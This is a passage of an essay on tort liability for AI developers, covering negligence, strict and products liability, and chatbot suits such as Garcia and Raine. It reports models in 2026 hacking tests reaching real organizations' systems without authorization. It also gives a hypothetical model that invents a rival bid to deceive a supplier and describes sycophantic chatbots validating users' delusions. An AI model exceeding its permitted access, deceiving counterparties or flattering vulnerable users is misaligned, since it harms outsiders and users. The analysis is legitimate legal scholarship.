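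A third proposal looks at a system's accident record. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that a comparison with humans sets too low a bar, because AI should outperform people at many tasks, while a comparison with other algorithms is often impossible because there are too few. He would combine them. An algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than all the actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing:

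combined rate = (human accidents + AI accidents) ÷ (human activity + AI activity)

Suppose human drivers cover 90 million miles with 180 accidents, and self-driving cars cover 10 million miles with 10 accidents. The combined rate is 190 accidents in 100 million miles, or 1.9 per million. A new system with 1.5 accidents per million miles meets the standard, although it is worse than the average self-driving car. If self-driving cars later cover 90 million of the 100 million miles and neither group's accident rate changes, the combined rate falls to 1.1 and the same system fails. The standard therefore becomes stricter as good algorithms spread, which Diamantis counts as one of its advantages.

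Accident rates are hard to measure for frontier models. A general-purpose model does thousands of kinds of work, so it has no simple basis for comparison like miles driven, and a rare catastrophe has no accident rate until it happens. The test works better for routine tasks. In the hospital case, a court could compare how often people and AI systems doing the same job delete records by mistake.

Diamantis's test may not be a negligence test at all, because it judges a system's aggregate results rather than the developer's conduct. A developer that took every known precaution would fail if its system had a bad record, and a reckless developer with a good record would pass. Diamantis offers the test as a gentler alternative to strict liability, and it is gentler in that a company with a better-than-average system pays nothing.

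### Could a few companies set a low custom?

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they compete with one another. If they all skip the same tests, each can say it followed industry practice. This is a realistic concern because when OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

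This objection is very strong against a professional standard but weaker against ordinary negligence, because *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* allow a court to find a whole trade careless, and Choi applies the same rule to AI. If even one company runs a test or keeps a dangerous model off the market, the claimant would also have the kind of comparison that General Motors provided in the Tesla case.

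Cases are difficult when no company has taken the precaution. A claimant might then call as witnesses outside researchers who have shown that it works, or the developer's own safety staff who asked for it. But much of AI safety research is experimental, and if the method is too, Choi's point about cutting-edge research favors the developer. The claimant's best authority would be *Helling*, which courts have rarely followed.

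A developer might also argue that delay itself counts as part of the burden of precaution in the Hand formula. That argument is fair if the delay keeps a useful medical model from patients. It is weaker if the developer loses customers to a rival that skipped its tests, since the rival owed the same duty of care.

Litigation may also be too slow to correct a bad custom. The newsletter fathomai argues that AI will have changed so much by the time of a verdict that companies will learn almost nothing from the outcome about what to do next. This is too pessimistic about simple precautions that go out of date slowly, such as keeping logs and acting on warnings, but the delay is a serious problem for any standard that depends on particular tests.

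### When the loss is only financial or emotional

Even a plainly careless developer may owe nothing if the victim's loss was purely financial. Suppose a company uses a model to negotiate with its suppliers, and the model invents a rival bid to push down a price. The supplier believes it and loses $200,000. If a human buyer had done this on purpose, the supplier could sue for fraud, which covers purely financial loss, and the buyer's employer would usually be liable too. But a model is not a legal person that can commit fraud, and neither its developer nor its user meant to deceive anyone. The supplier would have to sue for negligence instead, and most courts reject negligence claims for financial loss alone. Choi explains that courts see such losses as hard to measure and likely to expose defendants to almost unlimited claims, so they expect the parties to deal with them by contract. The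 supplier might have some claim against the company it traded with, but probably has none against the developer.

Negligence law limits claims for emotional harm in a similar way. A person who deliberately torments someone can be liable for the distress, but many courts still require a physical impact or physical symptoms if the harm was negligent, though they have relaxed this requirement somewhat. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who says of AI agents that do what would be a crime for a human that "no one could be liable under current law."

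In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developer liability but regards this gap as a serious defect. He would have judges draw on the existing law of intentional torts and crimes to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The supplier could then sue because the model's conduct resembled fraud, while a shop that lost a day's sales when a model went offline still could not. This limit largely addresses the fear of endless claims.

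The supplier would still have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard without access to the developer's records. Ramakrishnan therefore also proposes a malfunction inference, borrowed from products liability. If a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant may go to the jury without further evidence of breach, and the jury may, but need not, infer carelessness. In the hospital case, a model that erases patient records has surely violated such expectations, so the hospital would reach a jury, and the developer would use its test results to argue that it had been careful.

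Both proposals have problems, and the malfunction inference has the deeper one. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, but models often state falsehoods by mistake, so courts would need a way to tell a model's lies from its errors. The malfunction inference extends one that negligence law already allows. A jury may infer carelessness when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because barrels rarely do that if people handle them properly. But nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model that never misbehaves, so a model's misbehavior is weaker evidence that its developer was careless. The better argument for the inference is that the developer has the evidence and the victim does not.

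Treating developers as professionals would be another way to close part of the gap because, as Choi notes, the bar on claims for purely economic loss does not apply to malpractice. But professionals usually owe this duty of care to their clients, and the deceived supplier was not the developer's client.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had entered real companies' systems, and Anthropic's reports are detailed enough to argue a breach-of-duty case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. It appeared on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

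The tests measured how well the models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. One outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. In August the company discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January.

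A claimant would begin with foreseeability. Anthropic was deliberately testing hacking skills with the safeguards off, so it knew what a model might do if it found a real target. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its published reports on earlier models, so the general category of risk was known even though the exact accident may have been new.

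The claimant would then name a precaution Anthropic could have taken, such as checking before the tests began that the environment had no internet connection, or blocking outside traffic itself instead of relying on its partner. Such a step was needed because telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that security specialists likewise conclude that the main lesson concerns operational controls. The check takes little effort, and since all four incidents involved one partner, a single thorough inspection of that partner's setup might have prevented all four.

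Anthropic's lawyers would answer that the company hired a specialist to build the tests, and that a business is not usually liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. They would add that running such tests without safeguards is standard practice, since the purpose is to learn what the model can do, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute did the same in its own testing. Accidents were also very rare. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Finally, the lawyers would argue that reasonable care requires testing, so a court should hesitate to make it more expensive.

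The rarity argument is weaker than it looks, because a failure that happens once in 23,500 runs is likely to happen eventually to a company that does 141,006 of them. Isolating the tests would also have protected every run in a faulty environment. The contractor argument depends on what Anthropic asked its partner to guarantee and whether it checked. Courts can also hold a company liable for a contractor's negligence if the work is especially dangerous, and the company remains responsible for its own failure to supervise. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which will have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's findings could provide evidence of how Anthropic supervised its partner. On the facts published so far, the claimant has the better case on the failure to isolate the tests.

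The case on delay is closer. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, which its first search missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, looking first for simple signs of internet access such as public web addresses. The claimant would say that Anthropic could have run such a search during the tests, and that if the other three incidents came later, an alarm in January might have prevented them. Anthropic could reply that the first stage of the scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, nearly 2 percent of the total, and that a closer review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No staff could have followed up that many alarms. But most of those transcripts did not come from hacking tests, and in a test that should have no outside connection, one alarm on the network would have been enough.

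Anthropic has since changed its practices. Federal evidence rules bar a claimant from using later improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The rules do allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.

Even if the organizations proved breach, they might not recover. If their only loss was paying staff to investigate and clean up, a court could reject the claim as purely economic loss, although Choi notes that judges have made exceptions in data breach cases. They would have a clearer claim under Ramakrishnan's proposals, since knowingly breaking into someone's computer is a crime when a person does it. Under strict liability, they would win by showing that the models entered their systems and caused a loss that the law recognizes, even if Anthropic had checked the connection before every test.

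## When does the law impose liability without fault, and would frontier AI qualify?

To win on that basis, the three organizations would need an existing rule that makes a developer liable however careful it was. American tort law has three candidates: strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, products liability, and vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's torts. Judges developed these rules in cases about explosives, consumer goods and human workers, and none fits a frontier model neatly.

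### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a case about a flooded coal mine. In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, had an engineer and contractors build him a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly. When the reservoir was partly full, water burst down a shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, and the law of the time did not make him liable for his contractors' carelessness, but Fletcher still won. Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords approved his reasoning, and Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

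The facts resemble the 2026 test incidents, in which models escaped from enclosures built by an outside partner. But English courts have since narrowed the rule so much that it would rarely help anyone against a developer. In *Read v. J. Lyons* (1947), a munitions inspector was injured when a shell exploded inside a factory, and she lost her case because nothing had escaped from the premises. Since *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), only people with an interest in the affected land can claim.

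After early refusals such as *Losee*, courts in most American states instead accepted some version of the rule and extended it from things kept on land to dangerous activities in general. According to *Just Strict Liability*, judges and scholars usually explain this category as a backup for activities that escape negligence law because they are reasonable, but that are extraordinarily dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of dynamite, which tunnels and mines need but which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even if everyone is careful.

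Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors for judges to weigh, and no single factor has to be decisive.

| Factor | Blasting in a town | Training and releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Rock and vibration often cause damage | Small errors are frequent, but experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe |
| The harm is likely to be great | Deaths and wrecked buildings | Possibly far greater than from any blast |
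| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Debris can go astray after careful work | Nobody can guarantee how a model will behave, though some accidents have simple causes |
| The activity is uncommon | Few people blast | Few companies train such models, but many people use them |
| The place is unsuitable | Acceptable in a desert, dangerous in a town | Location hardly matters |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Blasting is often valuable, and courts apply strict liability anyway | Disputed |

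Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier development with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however secure the cage was. He relies mainly on the risk of catastrophe. In his view, a judge who accepts that there is a significant risk of advanced AI wiping out humanity should also class its training and release as abnormally dangerous. He concedes that this would significantly extend existing law, but thinks it follows from the purpose of the abnormally dangerous category.

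Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, relies more on the acknowledgment by AI's creators that they do not know what their technology can do. She concludes that strict liability suits the resulting harms. She also applies the factors to an AI tool for managing people's health, so her argument could reach well beyond frontier models. She would add insurance like that under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal scheme for nuclear accidents. Ignorance seems a weaker basis than Weil's, because the doctrine concerns high-risk activities, and not knowing the risk of an activity does not show that the risk is high.

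Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in 2024 that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, since only a few firms do it and the risks might prove unusually large. They added that courts are generally hesitant to add activities to that category.

The Third Restatement (2010) makes strict liability harder to establish. Section 20 replaces the six factors with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under the older test, a judge could let a very grave danger make up for weakness on another factor, but an activity that fails either requirement of section 20 does not qualify.

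### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan first rejects strict liability for every harm a model helps someone cause. Suppose a model is such a good programming tutor that a novice learns enough from it to break into a stranger's crypto wallet. Hardly any court would hold the developer liable merely because the model taught well. Supporters of strict liability can avoid this problem by limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help. Ramakrishnan also has three objections to this narrower rule.

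Courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on companies that sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a handgun case, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse. The Third Restatement takes the same view of gun sales. If a criminal used a released model to attack a power grid, the developer would argue that the attacker, not the company, had carried on the dangerous activity.

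This objection is much weaker when the developer still has the model. A company that trains a model with advanced hacking abilities and tests it on its own servers is more like someone storing dynamite than a gun shop. Even a released model may stay on the developer's servers while customers send it requests, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as giving up control. A company that publishes the weights has clearly given up control, so the doctrine could be hardest to apply to releases that no one can reverse.

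The second objection concerns common usage. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build them. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Supporters can answer that only a handful of companies do frontier training, but the commentary to section 20 treats gas mains and electric wires as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings in a community. A judge could call chatbots common for the same reason, though this would be harder with an experimental model that nobody outside the company has used.

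Third, Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own seems dangerous, but it is harder to classify a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or one that finds them only in simple code. He sees no natural boundary, only a declining risk of serious harm, and negligence courts already weigh that risk against the reasons for release. The objection is sound, but a legislature could overcome it with a statute that names particular capabilities or sets a threshold of damage. Legislatures often draw arbitrary lines, and judges deciding one case at a time have less freedom to do so.

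Even if a court found frontier AI abnormally dangerous, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes it so. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles away frightened mother minks on a fur farm into killing their kittens. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the danger of blasting lies in flying debris and violent shaking, not in frightening animals. If frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it could help cause a pandemic or cripple a power grid, a hospital with missing records is in much the same position as the mink farmer.

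The other limit is that courts prefer negligence where care would have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a Chicago rail yard. Judge Richard Posner declined to hold the manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable, reasoning that the chemical had not eaten through the tank and that somebody had probably failed to maintain or inspect the car. A court could apply the same reasoning to the 2026 test incidents. Although models in testing are the closest match to stored dynamite, checking the internet connection would have contained the models in those incidents.

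The case for strict liability is therefore strongest when a model is still under its developer's control, has capabilities few others have, and causes large-scale physical harm despite sound precautions. Even then, the outcome would depend heavily on the judge. *Just Strict Liability* objects that once the category of abnormally dangerous activities becomes a tool of policy, nothing stops officials from classifying activities they favor as ordinarily dangerous. A legislature can settle the matter by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous, as a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do.

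### Products liability

Products liability developed for goods that strangers buy in large numbers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* recounts how contract law had long governed most disputes over products but broke down with the rise of large corporations and mass manufacturing. In 1965 the Second Restatement proposed strict liability for sellers of defective products, and most states adopted it. A claimant must prove one of three kinds of defect.

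A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. Liability for these defects is truly strict, because even an excellent factory produces some cracked bottles. Software has few manufacturing defects because its copies, including copies of a model's weights, are normally identical. Every copy of the model that wiped the hospital's records had the same tendency to delete files, and courts usually treat a flaw in a whole product line as a design defect.

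AI may blur this distinction. Developers often write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or, in the hospital's case, "do not delete patient records". Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that any harm such a measure was meant to prevent departs from what the developer intended, so it fits the Third Restatement's definition of a malfunction. A careful developer would be strictly liable whenever its measure failed, while a less careful competitor that wrote no such measure would escape this form of liability. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". His warning deserves attention because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

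Courts use two tests for design defects, sometimes both in the same state. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A hospital does not expect a filing assistant to erase its files, so it would have a good argument that the assistant is defective. But California, for example, limits this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and few people have settled expectations about an AI agent with access to a hospital network.

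Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the design's risks with its benefits, usually by considering whether a safer alternative was available. Suppose the developer could have made the model ask a person to confirm each deletion. Over the model's life, this would cost users $3 million in lost time and prevent $12 million in expected losses. The original design is defective because the safer one costs less than the harm it would prevent. Hand's formula makes the same comparison, with B at $3 million and P × L at $12 million, so the developer is also in breach. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the Third Restatement of 1998 moved design defects to risk-utility, bringing them closer to negligence.

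Some differences remain. The jury evaluates the product instead of the company's behavior, and in California the burden of proof shifts once the claimant shows that the design caused harm. The standard jury instruction then requires a verdict against the manufacturer unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer with no record of why it omitted the confirmation step could lose for that reason alone.

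The third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable danger. This too is close to negligence, because it depends on whether the warnings were reasonable. If the developer knew that the model sometimes deleted files and did not tell the hospital, the claim would be strong. In the original example, no test had revealed the behavior, so the developer could hardly have described it. It might still have warned that models with access to files can make destructive mistakes.

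### Harm that products liability may miss

All of this assumes that a model is a product, which courts are divided on, and that somebody sold or distributed it. Ramakrishnan gives examples of harms that the second assumption leaves out. Suppose a developer never releases a model but uses it as a sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks his brother. The brother has no products claim because the company sold the board's users nothing that contained the model. There is also no sale if a disloyal employee steals the weights and uses them to kill people, or if a spy at an outside laboratory copies a model that the developer lent it for testing. In each case the injured people could still sue for negligence.

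It is less clear whether a developer that releases a model for free is a distributor. The Third Restatement covers companies that give products away to promote some other business, so a developer that publishes its weights to gain a commercial advantage may well qualify, while one that publishes them purely for research almost certainly does not. Courts could expand the category to include research releases, but everyone in the chain of distribution of a defective product is normally liable, so the expansion might also make a hobbyist liable for a free application built on the published model.

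Ramakrishnan also thinks that the design tests focus a jury's attention on the wrong thing. Training finds a model's weights through automated trial and error, so nobody designed them the way an engineer designs a brake. Asking about "an alternative design" is a roundabout way to raise the complaint that the company tested too little or that its staff ignored signs of misuse. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is much more hopeful about products liability law and values its focus on defects in the AI products themselves. Elsewhere she has argued that a claimant can cite a developer's choices about training data and testing as evidence in a products claim. That answers the objection when carelessness left a flaw in the model, but not when a sound model reaches the wrong customer because an employee failed to check who was asking for it.

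Bystanders have had particular trouble with product liability claims. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a maker of the ammonium nitrate fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed the products claim, partly because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, few buyers of a capable AI model would consider it less safe than they expected just because a terrorist could use the same capabilities.

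### Vicarious liability

An employer is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. Several scholars propose that developers or users should be liable for AI agents in the same way. The proposal is most attractive in the case of the supplier whom a model deceived by inventing a rival bid. If a court treated the model's conduct as fraud, the developer or user would have to pay for the supplier's loss.

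However, an employer is liable only if the employee commits a tort, which is a breach of a legal duty, and AI agents have no legal duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two ways to address this. A court could pretend that the agent has duties and consider whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Or the law could impose real duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. The institute prefers real duties in some cases, because the comparison with a human doesn't work when an agent does something no human could, such as making copies of itself and delegating work to them.

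The pretense works tolerably well for conduct that would be deliberate in a human. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in saying that a system that pursues goals intended to hire a hitman, whether or not it is conscious. The pretense is more awkward for negligence. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made the answer up, a court might compare it with a careless expert. If it took the answer from a faulty database supplied by the developer, a court would have to consider whether it was reasonable for the model to rely on its developer. The harm is the same in both cases, and what should matter is whether the company was careless.

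Comparing accident rates, as Diamantis proposes, would avoid speculation about a model's reasoning, but the comparison can become circular. If nearly all competent doctors come to use the same diagnostic model, its error rate becomes the profession's, and by that measure the model can never be negligent. Other jobs have no obvious human counterpart, as in Ramakrishnan's example of an AI assistant that runs a house and burns it down.

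It is also unclear who the employer is. An agent negotiating for a company works for that company, and its developer looks more like the school that trained it. Once someone has downloaded an open model, it no longer acts on the developer's behalf in any ordinary sense. Vicarious liability could therefore miss the developer even when its carelessness was the real cause of the harm. Ramakrishnan would rather protect fraud victims by widening the duty of care, which could also cover a careless testing firm or data supplier that never employed the model. A wider duty seems the better way to hold developers liable, though vicarious liability has some merit for businesses that use agents as they would staff.

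### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts can also keep the requirement of negligence but make it easier to prove. The leading American example is *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a California waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it badly. She could not say what the bottling company had done wrong, but the California Supreme Court upheld her verdict under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Sound bottles do not normally explode when handled properly, so the jury could infer that the company had overfilled the bottle or failed to find a flaw in it.

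Justice Traynor agreed with the result but thought the inference was a roundabout way to reach it. He would have made the manufacturer liable without a finding of negligence, partly because an injured person cannot know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. His court adopted strict products liability in 1963, in an opinion he wrote. In *Escola*, however, negligence law was enough to compensate the waitress.

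The jury is ordinarily free to accept or reject this inference, but a stronger form shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, much as the 1838 steamboat statute did. The California court went nearly as far in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say who had hurt him, so the court called on the doctors and nurses to explain the injury.

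Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference takes the ordinary form, though he also raises the stronger one. He relies on the Third Restatement, under which the accident must be of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by the class of people to which the defendant belongs. He avoids the older version of the doctrine, which depends on whether the defendant had "exclusive control" of the thing that caused the damage, because control is weak evidence of whether a developer was careless.

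Whether AI accidents are of that type depends on how much care reduces them. Suppose that of every 100 million filing tasks, careless developers' models handle 20 million and wrongly delete records 10 times per million tasks, while careful developers' models handle the other 80 million and wrongly delete records twice per million.

share due to careless developers = 200 ÷ (200 + 160) = 56 percent

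A deletion then more likely than not came from a careless developer. If the careful developers' rate is 4 per million, they cause 320 deletions and the careless share falls to 38 percent. The deletion alone then no longer justifies inferring carelessness. Nobody has such figures for frontier models. The inference is most convincing for behavior that known safeguards nearly always prevent, and least convincing for failures that surprise even careful laboratories.

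The developer holds the evidence, which is another reason to reverse the burden, whatever these odds are. It also has most of the experts. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and staff many of the independent testing groups, that some probably still hold shares, and that the groups depend on the companies for access to models. A claimant may therefore struggle to find an expert willing to testify. If the burden were reversed, a careful developer would have to pay to prove its care, but that is a lighter penalty than Geistfeld's perfection tax because the developer can still win.

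Even if the burden of proof on breach were reversed, the hospital would still have to prove causation. Weil considers this a major reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Her family could not rule out that a normal dose would also have caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

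That is a good answer when the claimant has strong evidence of carelessness, but it is more troubling when combined with the malfunction inference. If a jury inferred breach from the deletion and then causation from the breach, the hospital would have proved little beyond the deletion, and the developer would in effect be strictly liable. A court that adopts both rules should at least let the developer rebut each inference.

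### Different rules for different harms

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue against a single rule for AI in general, which is the aim of most of these proposals. They think lawyers have exaggerated the difficulty of opaque models, since a court can judge whether a company's conduct was reasonable, or a design defective, without reconstructing what happened inside the system. They find it harder to choose between uniform and varied rules. They expect that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually prove unworkable, even though tort law has moved for centuries toward a single standard of care. Depending on the setting, they would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or rules made by legislatures.

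In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) sorts the cases by who can reduce and who can insure the risk that remains after everyone has taken care. He rejects strict liability for AI financial advice because the remaining risk is a fall in the market, which hits all customers at once and which no adviser can control or insure against. Strict liability better suits physical injuries that strike people one at a time and that the company can make rarer.

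Sorting cases by harm has a practical advantage over sorting them by capability, because a court knows what harm occurred, but courts may never agree on where a dangerous capability begins. However, it leaves developers uncertain about which rule will apply, because one general-purpose model can give medical advice, write software and manage money. A wrongly deleted file might lead to a products claim if a paying hospital was using the model, and to a negligence claim if the developer was still testing it.

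## What have courts decided so far in lawsuits against AI developers?

American courts have decided very little about which of these rules governs AI developers. Most of the suits concern chatbots and the people who confided in them, and most of the rulings decide only whether a case may continue. When a defendant asks at the start for a claim to be dismissed, the judge assumes that everything the claimant alleges is true and considers whether those facts would support the claim. A claimant whose claim survives this stage hasn't proved anything yet, but can demand the developer's internal documents and question its staff under oath. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict against a developer over a death or injury linked to a chatbot.

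### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order by Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. According to the complaint, its founders had developed a conversational model at Google, which declined to release it for safety reasons. They left in 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

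Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit the school basketball team and wrote in his journal about falling in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the chatbots' messages to him were sexual, and one chatbot claimed to be a licensed therapist. His human therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he took his own life, moments after exchanging messages with the *Game of Thrones* character.

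Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself. She allowed the claims for products liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment to proceed. She also let Garcia argue that Google, knowing from its own research that the underlying model was defective, had aided the company by supplying it with tailored computing services. A cloud provider that serves a frontier developer could face a similar claim, though few would have Google's inside knowledge.

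The company argued that its app was a service, so products liability could not apply. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and they have rejected claims that a video game's story inspired a killing. Conway found that courts were split on virtual platforms. A California court had likened Facebook to a service, while a federal court had compared particular features of social media apps to physical goods. A Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit alleging that the app had distracted a driver.

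The judge therefore treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design choices, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The design choices included the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the chatbots' programmed human mannerisms, such as stuttering. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the order as extending to chatbots the approach that courts had already taken to social media, which looks at particular functions instead of software as a whole.

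The negligence claim required a duty of care. Florida law normally makes someone responsible for preventing another person's suicide only if they have custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. Conway relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take care. She reasoned that the company had created such a risk by releasing the app. The same reasoning would cover a frontier developer that offers a model from its own servers. A developer that had published the model's weights might reply that it could no longer control the risk, and the claimant would answer that the developer could have controlled it before publication.

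Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech, a defense that could defeat both negligence and strict liability claims. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller can assert the rights of customers whom the law forbids to buy. But the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech, and she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" so early in the case. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett doubted whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove. The question remains open, and it matters most for harm done through conversation, since few people would consider breaking into a computer to be a form of speech.

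In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope, but he also thought such suits might extinguish the AI industry. This case will not show which possibility is correct, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with similar suits by other families, on undisclosed terms.

### The suits over ChatGPT

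The largest group of cases is against OpenAI in California. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, took his own life. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* has two counts of strict products liability, for defective design and failure to warn, and two counts of negligence on the same grounds. Claimants may plead such alternatives and need to win on only one. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a June complaint over another death, has the same four counts.

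The Raines' allegation about testing matters differently in negligence and strict liability. They say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch it a day before a Google event. In negligence, the rushed testing would itself be the breach, but the Raines would also have to show that proper testing would have prevented Adam's death. In strict liability, it is only background evidence, because the jury judges the finished product. If OpenAI proved that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, the negligence claim would be much weaker, but the Raines could still win by showing that the design was defective.

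OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury could treat those responses as evidence that a safeguard worked, or that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". His estate sued separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

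In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve suits, including those of the Raines and First County Bank, be coordinated under one trial judge. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. The lawyers who requested it said that all their cases challenged the same features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, and sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever a user says. They also alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. According to AI Productivity, a central claim is that OpenAI had received internal warnings that GPT-4o was "dangerously sycophantic".

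Murphy's order of February 3, 2026 paused the cases and barred further arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a coordinating judge took over. Since then, the court appears not to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or set a trial date. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in San Francisco on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

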